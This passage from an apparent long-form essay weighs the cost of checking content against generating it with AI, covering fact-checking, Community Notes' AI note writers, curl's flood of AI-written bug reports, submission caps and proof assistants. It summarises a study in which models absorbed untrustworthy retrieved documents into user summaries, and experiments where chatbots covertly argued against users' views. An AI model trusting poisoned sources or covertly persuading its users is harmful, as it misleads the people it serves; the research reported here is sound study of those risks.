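flaws that still work. Take N = 100 and let both sides make the same effort. If each finds 10 flaws, the attacker keeps 9. If each finds 50, the attacker keeps 25. At 90 each the number is back down to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Small budgets favour the attacker because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. Large budgets favour the defender, who eventually repairs nearly everything there is to find.

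Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, and they give four conditions that together guarantee it. Fully defending a point must stop an attack there, and a defender with enough money must be able to defend every point fully. At some lower level of spending, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

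Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a wall around a ship. Suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, so 25 get through out of 100 and 250 out of 1,000. If both sides grow at the same rate, the damage grows with them.

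Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions can also be applied to misinformation, which they do not discuss. Fact-checkers can cover every false claim only if the number of distinct claims is limited. A program has a finite number of flaws, but people can keep inventing false claims, such as another secret letter to another set of banks. If language models mostly produce new claims, the contest resembles missile defence, and the number of unchecked claims rises with spending. Fact-checkers can catch up if the models mostly reword a few hundred familiar stories.

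A finished fact-check may also fail to stop a claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The model argued either for the theory or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Corrections given afterwards reversed the increase in belief. This suggests that corrections can work on people who receive them, but a published fact-check may never reach most of the people who saw the original claim.

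### One check for many copies

The cost ratio compares one check with one output. False claims usually circulate in many copies, and a single check can serve all of them. Let V be the cost of checking a claim, G the cost of generating one article that makes it, and m the cost of recognising that an article repeats a claim somebody has already checked. For k articles that make the same claim, the ratio becomes

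(V/k + m) / G.

If recognising a repeated claim is free, the VEX-Bench averages imply that checking the claim costs less than generating the articles once 13 articles share it. If the check is a $120 human investigation, about 8,300 articles must share the claim. If recognising a repeat costs more than generating one, checking costs more than generation however many copies there are.

ClaimReview supports this kind of reuse because each tag records the claim, the speaker, the date and the rating in a standard form. By June 2024 the Reporters' Lab database held more than 240,000 rated claims. Exact copies of a claim are trivial to recognise, but reworded or translated versions are harder. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists both rewording and translation among the ways adversaries can use language models.

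An adversary could avoid reuse altogether by making every claim different. Each claim would then need its own fact-check, but it would also have to gain an audience separately. Fact-checkers could ignore any claim that gained none.

### Reach and demand

In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, because false content was already plentiful and people's demand for it limited how much they consumed. If they were right, most of the additional false content would go unread, and little of it would need checking.

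Models have become much more persuasive since then. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed with people, including championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and they raised nearly three times as much in real charity donations as the canvassers did. Much of the advantage seems to come from how easily the systems generate text, which let them supply more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI system limited to human writing speed and length.

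Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems can persuade people but argues that getting their attention is the hard part. Part of his evidence comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which counts both the cost of getting a message to voters and the chance that they will accept it. Simon reports its estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. This saving of between a quarter and a half is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing. For $48, an adversary could generate about 3,300 articles at the average price in VEX-Bench, so even cheaper articles would hardly change the cost of a campaign that has to find its own readers.

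*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

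The open conversation was about ten times as effective as two months of covert argument. Kalla argues that this is because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the political risk. But the two treatments differed in openness as well as in how much argument people encountered, so the result does not isolate the effect of exposure. It also concerns opinions about one policy, whereas a false report of a bank failure could do its damage in an afternoon without changing anyone's politics.

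Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if persuasive AI worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of such effects. This is some evidence that persuasive AI doesn't work outside experiments, although successful covert campaigns are the hardest to observe.

### Two campaigns that found an audience

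Two campaigns made public in October 2026 show what well-funded operators spent their effort on. In *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, OpenAI describes banning ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under false names. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the company rated them 5 and 4 on a six-point severity scale and had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

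The Russian operators controlled a research centre that appeared to study relations between India and Latin America. They recruited local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research, not AI text (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. But they mainly used it to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so the operators may have written more with other tools.

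The Iranian operators used invented journalists to offer articles to news outlets, which published or republished nearly 100 of them. They also posted AI-written comments on social media in bulk, but these appear to have drawn little attention. The articles took far more effort to produce than the comments, but they came with an editor's approval and an outlet's existing readers.

This supports the view that distribution limits influence more than production does, at least for campaigns that must win over the public. But false claims that are easy to produce can still do harm. Antoniuk reports that some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Once a front organisation has readers, each further forgery takes very little effort. The argument also doesn't apply when the recipient has already agreed to read whatever arrives. Someone who sends a false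 bug report to a software project, or a worthless paper to a journal, needs to reach only the person whose job is to check it.

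## Cheaper fact-checks: crowds, AI writers and proof of origin

In the United States, Meta replaced professional fact-checks with a system modeled on Community Notes, which Twitter, now X, began testing in 2021. Volunteers write corrections, called notes, and other volunteers judge them, so the platform pays no fact-checkers. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes.

### How a note reaches the public

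A contributor who thinks a post is misleading proposes a short note with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows the note beneath the post to everyone once its score passes a threshold.

The score is not an average of the ratings. The system fits a model to all the ratings on the platform, in which

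rating ≈ b + g + h + v × s.

Here b is a baseline for the whole platform, g is how generous the rater is, v is the rater's viewpoint, s is the note's slant and h is the note's helpfulness score. The system infers each v from past agreement and disagreement, without any input about the raters' politics. On X, the inferred viewpoints closely track the division between left and right.

Suppose b is 0.5, all raters are equally generous (g = 0), and v is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. Fifteen raters on the left call a note helpful (1) and five on the right call it unhelpful (0). The note has 75% approval, but its helpfulness score h stays at 0 because a slant of −0.5 accounts for every rating, giving 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. If all 20 raters call a note helpful, no slant can account for the ratings on both sides, and h rises to about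 0.5.

The rule prevents one side from publishing notes just by outnumbering the other, but it also rejects accurate notes that one side dislikes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the rumour. People and AI systems both proposed notes, but none passed.

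### A field test of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One language model searched the web and X for evidence, and a second decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The second model declined 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of these posts, and Li and Bakker compared the AI and human notes using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

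Raters of every political leaning judged the AI notes more helpful than the human notes. On average, 89.6% of neutral raters' ratings on an AI note were "helpful", compared with 76.8% on a human note. The figures were 79.6% and 68.1% for raters on the left, and 73.1% and 67.5% for those on the right. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and unbiased language. They also more often called them unnecessary, in many cases because the system had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

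Yet only 13.07% of the AI notes reached public display, against 18.02% of the human notes. Timing complicates this comparison, because X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, while a person can write a note at once. On posts with both kinds, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes are visible for longer, and the median human note collected 51 ratings, against 22 for the median AI note.

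The number of ratings matters because the scoring system applies a fixed penalty that pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and the penalty has less effect as ratings accumulate. Suppose the penalty weighs as much as ten ratings and two notes would each score 0.5 without it. The note with 22 ratings then scores 0.5 × 22/32 = 0.34, and the note with 51 scores 0.5 × 51/61 = 0.42. With a threshold of 0.4, only the second appears, although raters liked both equally.

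Li and Bakker repeated the comparison on notes with more equal exposure, and the gap nearly vanished.

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The last row contains only 190 AI notes, too few to rule out a small difference in either direction. The preference for AI notes is also modest among raters who judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They rated the two equally 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

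All these figures measure approval. The rate of false acceptance is unknown because nobody independently checked whether the notes were true. When raters found fault with a note, they called it incorrect about as often whether an AI system or a person had written it.

### Cheap drafts and scarce ratings

X's own team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) that the number of notes reaching display each day, human and AI combined, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, as AI writers began working at scale. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human, which suggests that much of the AI output adds to what humans write.

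A before-and-after comparison cannot show how many notes people would have written without the AI writers, because human participation may have been falling for other reasons. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported research in which note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all declined in the three months after the launch of Grok, X's chatbot. Users who can ask a chatbot whether a post is true may have less reason to request a note.

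A small model can now draft a note for about $0.002, according to *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*. The model was trained on 3,237 notes that raters had found helpful. It learned to write a direct correction ending in a link, but not to base its claims on evidence. Even when the system supplied the evidence, the model partly copied it and partly made things up. Its factual score was 1.00 on 11 notes, compared with 3.50 on six notes for a leading model in the same system. These samples are tiny, but the failure matters because raters have to spend time on bad notes too.

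X's system drafts far more notes than it sends to raters. Over 28 days in June 2026, its largest feed offered the company's AI writer 682,889 posts. The writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. One of its notes was displayed on 946 of those posts, or one for every 81 posts with drafted notes. Other models discard most of the drafts before any person sees them. Another model checks early ratings every minute and withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs ten ratings to be displayed, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer.

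AI-written notes still need many human ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of the seven months to March 2026, counted 304 ratings for each displayed AI note and 908 for each displayed human note, including ratings of notes that were not displayed. If a rating takes one minute, each displayed AI note takes about five hours of volunteers' time. At $30 an hour, that time would be worth $152, or 76,000 times the cost of the cheapest draft. X does not pay the volunteers, but it cannot buy more of their attention as it can buy more computation.

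In the same study, 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes were displayed, which reverses the order in Li and Bakker's test. This is probably because the study covered notes on all posts. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged, while people also write notes on obscure posts that few raters see.

Asking volunteers to improve the drafts uses even more of their attention. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The revisions raised the notes' helpfulness scores, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters, and only 40.9% of those who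 rated a first version came back for the second. Ratings restart with each new version, so an improved note can lose the votes it needs to appear.

### From a displayed note to a changed belief

A note on a post can change what readers believe only if they see it while the post is still spreading and accept it. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, distinguish between adding a note and changing beliefs in a review of 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025. Crowds can annotate posts faster and in greater numbers than professionals, but many notes never become visible and others come too late to stop the early spread.

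Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If a post has by then received 80% of the reposts it would otherwise get, a 46% cut in the remainder prevents only about 9% of the total. In Li and Bakker's test, the median successful human note took 5.9 hours to appear and the median AI note 7.4 hours. A drop in reposts also does not show that readers changed their minds, since some may just avoid sharing a post with a correction attached.

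The review rates professional and crowd fact-checking as moderate on both trust and impact, but rates professionals low to moderate on scale and crowds high. One of the studies compared the two directly and found no significant difference in how much they reduced misinformation. The ratings are coarse because the studies measured different outcomes and 13 of the 21 concerned Community Notes or its pilot.

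A crowd that can check many claims may still miss those that professionals consider important. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. After the US midterm elections in November, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that Meta's contributors had added notes to politicians' posts, though some of the notes did not check a fact.

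For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers, who considered crowds useful for quick corrections and low-stakes claims but no substitute for expert investigation. The fact-checkers have an interest in saying so, but DiResta's experience partly supports them. Her AI writer often cannot open the websites of state and local governments, which block automated visitors, so it cannot use the information there until a journalist or fact-checker publishes it elsewhere.

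### Automated checkers and their evidence

Web searches made up most of the cost of checking an article in *VEX-Bench*. A checker that already has the relevant document can avoid this expense and only has to decide whether the document supports the claim.

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to comments in peer reviews that may misstate what a scientific paper contains. Having a large model reread the whole paper for every comment is expensive, so the large model reads only the comment and rewrites it as a few explicit statements. A much cheaper model then checks each statement against the paper, returning a probability rather than text. The comment receives the score of its weakest statement.

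PremiseCheck costs about half as much as having GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, read the paper for each comment, and it is about as accurate. But neither method is very accurate. Given one correct and one incorrect comment, PremiseCheck gives the incorrect one the lower score 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. The saving is useful for sorting comments, but an editor could not rely on the verdicts.

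Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report better results on a different task, checking whether a supplied text supports a claim. Their system, which their company sells, combines the answers of up to three models. On a benchmark of 29,320 claims, it accepted an average of 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, matching the best published checker. It therefore wrongly accepted 22.8% of unsupported claims. At these rates, if 5% of the claims in a set were unsupported, only about 18% of the system's warnings would be right.

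In Hobbs and Hinson's study, two fast models settled 20% of the claims by themselves and were right on 98.7% of those. The system consulted a slower, more expensive model on nearly all the rest, so a cheap first check saves only part of the expense. Hobbs and Hinson give no cost per claim.

Both tests supply the evidence and assume it is true. A checker that works perfectly on such a test would still approve a false claim if a false document supported it. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tested 19 models from 2025 or earlier on 60 invented scenarios in which a search returned an untrustworthy document. The models had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user. Depending on the model, they included it in 62% to 98% of cases. When they also received a fact-check of the document and a warning about its source, they included it in 0% to 32% of cases.

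The defence works well, but someone has to produce the fact-check and the warning, and both need trustworthy evidence. An adversary who can publish one false article can also publish several that confirm it.

### Verifying the origin

It is often much easier to check who issued a document than whether its contents are true. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. If the Indian prime minister's office signed its letters, the process would work as follows.

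1. The office generates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. For each letter, its software calculates a hash, a short number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one character.
3. The software uses the private key and the hash to calculate a signature, which it attaches to the letter.
4. A reader's software calculates the hash of the letter it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

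The test takes a tiny fraction of a second. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key, so the signature serves as a certificate for the letter's origin. The reader also has to know that the public key belongs to the office. An organisation the reader already trusts can confirm this in a signed statement.

Content credentials use the same method for photographs, video and other media. They follow a standard from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a supporting camera takes a picture, it records details such as the device and the time, adds a hash of the image, signs this record and stores it in the file. If someone crops the picture in a supporting program, the program adds a second signed record that describes the change and refers to the first. An image generator can also sign a record stating that AI made the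 picture. A viewer's software checks that the signatures are valid and that the latest hash matches the image.

Support is growing among device makers. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach credentials to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app, and Leica, Sony and others sell cameras that support the standard. The credentials often disappear before anyone sees them, because a screenshot does not copy them and many platforms remove them on upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial. A California law signed that month requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect such records and show them to users.

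In November 2026, X was testing a different method. The company wants to detect and tag posts that AI may have generated, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). Such a detector estimates a post's origin and can flag human posts or miss AI ones, whereas a valid signature proves which key signed a file.

A signed statement can still be false. The Russian operators who ran a research centre in Latin America could have signed everything it published, and the signatures would have correctly identified the centre as the source. A camera will also sign a real photograph of a screen showing a fake image. Signing devices can also have faults. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon suspended its credentials service.

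A missing signature does not show that something is false. A witness may film a real event on a phone too old to sign the footage, and a whistleblower may remove the signature to avoid exposure. A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery when the supposed source signs consistently. Suppose half of the letters circulating in an official's name are genuine. If the office signs 20% of its letters, about 56% of the unsigned ones are forgeries, so a missing signature is very weak evidence. If it signs 99%, about 99% of the unsigned ones are forgeries.

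Even that inference fails for a supposed leak. The invented Federal Reserve story describes private letters, so readers would not expect the article to carry the Fed's signature.

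## When cheap submissions overload reviewers

Software projects, journals and conferences have to judge whatever people send them. They can accept submissions from anyone only if most people with nothing useful to send don't bother. Ma describes effort as a rough filter for scientific papers. It also protected software projects, because a plausible report of a security flaw took a skilled person hours or days to write.

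Suppose a project pays $500 for a real flaw, and someone who has barely looked at the code has a 1% chance of being right. The expected reward is $5, which is poor pay for a day's work but good pay for a few minutes with a language model. If people add 40 worthless reports to a queue of 20 that contains three real flaws, the share of reports that are real falls from 15% to 5%. By the screening formula, reviewers who miss nothing then need 20 checks to find each flaw instead of about seven.

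### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) puts the number of installations at about 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and is still one of its lead developers. In April 2019 curl began a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws. The rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026).

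By the end of 2023 the project had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 described real security flaws and 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining two-thirds were neither, but maintainers could usually dismiss them quickly.

Language models made bad reports look better. On 28 December 2023, a neat, detailed report described a memory error in curl. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error, then spent part of the day questioning the sender, whose answers contained more made-up details. A report in May 2025 included output from a fake debugging session that named a nonexistent function.

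According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's security team was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025. Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the team's seven members. The share of reports that the team confirmed as security flaws fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

Junk reports explain only part of the fall. The number of reports had roughly doubled, which would have cut a 15% share to about 7.5% if people had kept reporting real flaws at the old rate. The share fell further, so reports of real flaws must also have become less frequent. Stenberg suggests that researchers may have found the easy flaws in the first five years.

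He tried several ways to stop the junk. When he required senders to declare whether they had used AI, three or four admitted it before the admissions stopped. Senders he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

It is hard to tell how much this helped. In early February Stenberg thought it might make little difference, but a few weeks later he wrote that the flow had dropped substantially. By then curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, the platform that had hosted the bounty, to GitHub, which may have discouraged some senders. Money cannot be the only reason for the junk reports, since other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, had seen no meaningful rise in reports.

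### Better reports and more work

In March 2026 curl returned to HackerOne without offering rewards, and the reports that followed were much better. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were confirmed. Almost every sender had used AI. The table converts his figures into weekly work.

| Period | Reports per week | Confirmed share | Reviews per confirmed flaw | Confirmed flaws per week |
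|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to end of 2023 | 1.7 | 15% | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | below 5% | over 20 | under 0.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 15–16% | 6.5 | 1.1 |

Reviews per confirmed flaw fell by at least two-thirds between 2025 and April 2026. But the team had twice as many reports to review and at least six times as many flaws to repair. For each confirmed flaw, somebody has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, and write an advisory for users. By May, more than one report was arriving each day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them.

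The number of reports kept growing. In a weekly email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentioned about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days after it, roughly 20 times the 2025 rate. According to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), invented reports had practically disappeared by then, and all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI.

In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from a scanning service run by Anthropic. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the team judged five to be security flaws, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last finding described a flaw that its own advice would have introduced. The team therefore reviewed nine findings for each confirmed flaw, although 41 of the 45 identified something to fix. Curl had recently raised its standard for calling a minor problem a vulnerability,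 so this 11% rate is not strictly comparable with the 15–16% in April. Thirteen days after the email arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

Better AI tools thus removed most of the junk but increased the total work. The bottleneck moved from identifying made-up flaws to handling real ones, which involves more than writing a patch. Stenberg says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for an October talk, that assessing a report takes hours to days, and longer for better reports. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, he notes, the fix is usually quick. Users then have to install the new version.

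An attacker with the same tools can skip most of this work, because they need only one exploitable flaw and don't have to classify the other findings, repair anything or wait for users to update. Most of what the tools find in curl is minor. The October 2026 release fixed 22 flaws, only one of them high severity, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Many other findings depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Defenders could catch up if the flaws ran out, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but curl's developers add new ones as they change the code.

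Stenberg's slides also quote an estimate by Contrast Security, a security software company. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in wages. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to generate and would cost about $36 to review, roughly 400 times as much. The half-hour is an assumption, and curl's maintainers often need much longer.

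### Limits on research papers

arXiv is a server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Its volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. In September 2024 it received 20,569 submissions, and in September 2026 it received 40,363, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been allowed to submit only two papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. A rejected paper still counts towards the two, as 闻乐 (2026) of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI explains, because it has already taken up moderators' time.

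Submissions rose by another 4% in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen more without the cap. But the cap restrains only people who would otherwise submit at least three papers in a month, so the total can keep growing if more people submit one or two. It also applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors, so five co-authors could submit ten joint papers a month by taking turns. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this.

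STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has a somewhat different problem. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Such a paper may be correct, but its authors probably can't answer basic questions about it. When people had to work out a proof themselves, they usually learned enough to explain it, which also helped reviewers.

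For its 2027 meeting, STOC allows each person to be an author of at most five submissions. Authors can no longer be anonymous, and the organisers publish every submission. They hope this will discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains it.

The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each. The programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list from STOC shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, compared with about eight each if there had been 800 submissions.

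### What the remedies change and whom they burden

Caps reduce the number of submissions per person. They don't make each check easier, and they raise the share of good work only if the most prolific senders are also the worst. A newcomer with one paper loses nothing under arXiv's cap, but a newcomer who misunderstands the rules can use up a month's allowance on two rejections. The machine-learning conference ICLR is stricter with newcomers. Its *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* allow 20 papers per author but only one from anybody who has never published at a major conference in the field. A doctoral student in that position with two good papers has to hold one back.

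The strictest cap is to accept no submissions at all, as curl did with vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg wrote afterwards that the maintainers had recovered their energy and returned to neglected work. Anyone who found a flaw that month had to wait until August to report it, and he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

Fees and deposits make a bad submission cost the sender money. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 if the flaw was real, so senders would make money on average only if more than half their reports were confirmed. At the 2025 confirmation rate, someone who sent 100 reports would pay $1,000 and get back less than $100. But the average sender in April 2026 would also have lost about $7 per report, even though those reports were useful. A large reward would undo the deterrent. Under the old bounty, a 5% chance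 of the minimum $500 was worth $25, so a $10 fee would have stopped few people.

Stenberg decided against fees because international payments and refund disputes would create work, and because fees would deter some people with real findings. They would especially deter newcomers, who are least able to judge their chances and would pay for each mistake while they learned. Ending the bounty also reduces the incentive to send junk and needs no payment system, but it removes a source of income for honest researchers.

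Reputation can help reviewers decide which submissions to read first, but it is a weak filter when people can open new accounts freely. People with good records can also send bad reports, as the sender of the invented report in December 2023 had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Newcomers may wait longest, because they have no record and can build one only if somebody reads their work.

Penalties put an existing reputation or access at risk. arXiv can suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, according to *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (CERN Courier, 2026). References to papers that don't exist count as evidence. Moderators can confirm these quickly, but they catch only careless authors this way. A newcomer who trusts an AI tool's references once could lose access for a year.

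A runnable demonstration, a small program that triggers the claimed flaw, makes a report easier to verify. A maintainer can run it to see whether curl misbehaves, which quickly exposes an invented crash. Writing one used to take considerable skill, so requiring it also deterred people who had found nothing. Stenberg notes that it now takes "just a prompt or two", so the requirement no longer does much to limit the number of reports, though it still helps reviewers check them.

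A demonstration also can't show that a bug is a security risk. Anthropic's 45 findings came with demonstrations, and most turned out to be ordinary bugs. Newcomers with a good model can usually meet the requirement to provide a demonstration, but it may exclude honest reports of flaws that appear only on unusual hardware or with rare timing.

Curl similarly requires proposed code changes to pass about 200 automated jobs before a person spends time on them. In January 2026, Stenberg considered this sufficient. By October, AI-assisted proposals had increased steeply, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand the changes they were submitting. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

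STOC's videos are meant to test that understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear on screen and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Five papers require about two hours of recorded explanation, plus preparation. Watching all 1,665 videos would take reviewers about 700 hours, but they don't have to watch any. They can watch only the videos for papers they doubt, and may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

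A good talk is evidence that the author understands the proof, but the proof may still be wrong, so reviewers still have to check it. The rule can also cause a correct paper to be rejected because its author is nervous or speaks poor English. Newcomers with no experience of giving talks and no colleagues to rehearse with are most at risk, though authors can ask for an exemption.

Curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has a milder version of this test, asking people to explain a problem briefly in their own words. Writing the explanation takes a few minutes and saves maintainers from reading hundreds of lines of AI text. This is harder for people who write little English, and Stenberg had earlier defended their use of AI to translate or phrase a report.

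Another remedy is to find more reviewers. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to publish reports of low or medium severity instead of sending them privately, so that anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that each report will take as much work as before but hopes more people will share the work. Newcomers can learn from the public discussions and take part in them. Because attackers can also read public reports before a fix is available, the project still handles the more serious ones in private.

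## Checking mathematical proofs and programs

A machine can do most of the reading needed to check mathematical proofs and some properties of programs, whereas reviewers of bug reports and research papers have to read whatever they judge. But somebody must first write the argument in a language the machine can process, and until recently this usually took far more skilled work than a human review.

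### A referee and a proof assistant

A journal referee skips steps that look routine, fills small gaps, trusts cited theorems and concentrates on where mistakes seem likely. Much of the referee's confidence comes from outside the text. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Discussion* (Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025), a forum thread on AI-written proofs, that there is more evidence for a human proof than appears in the paper. Someone can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. A language model can write just as confidently about an argument that nobody has worked through, so a referee checking its proof loses this extra evidence.

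A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written as code. The following is a complete proof in Lean, the proof assistant used in most of the AI results described below.

```
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states the claim that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The second line proves it by applying `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem already in Lean's library, to a and b. Lean works out what the second line proves and compares the result with the first. If the second line used `Nat.add_comm b a` instead, it would prove b + a = a + b, and Lean would reject the proof. A referee would accept it, because the two equations are obviously equivalent.

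Lean's kernel, a program of several thousand lines that applies only the basic rules of the logic, makes the final check of every proof. Authors may find a proof with search programs, automated shortcuts or language models. These tools can be unreliable because the finished proof must be a chain of basic steps, and the kernel checks each one. A faulty search program may fail to find a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement unless the kernel has a bug or the axioms contradict each other. Specialists can read the whole kernel, and several people have written independent kernels that recheck the same proofs.

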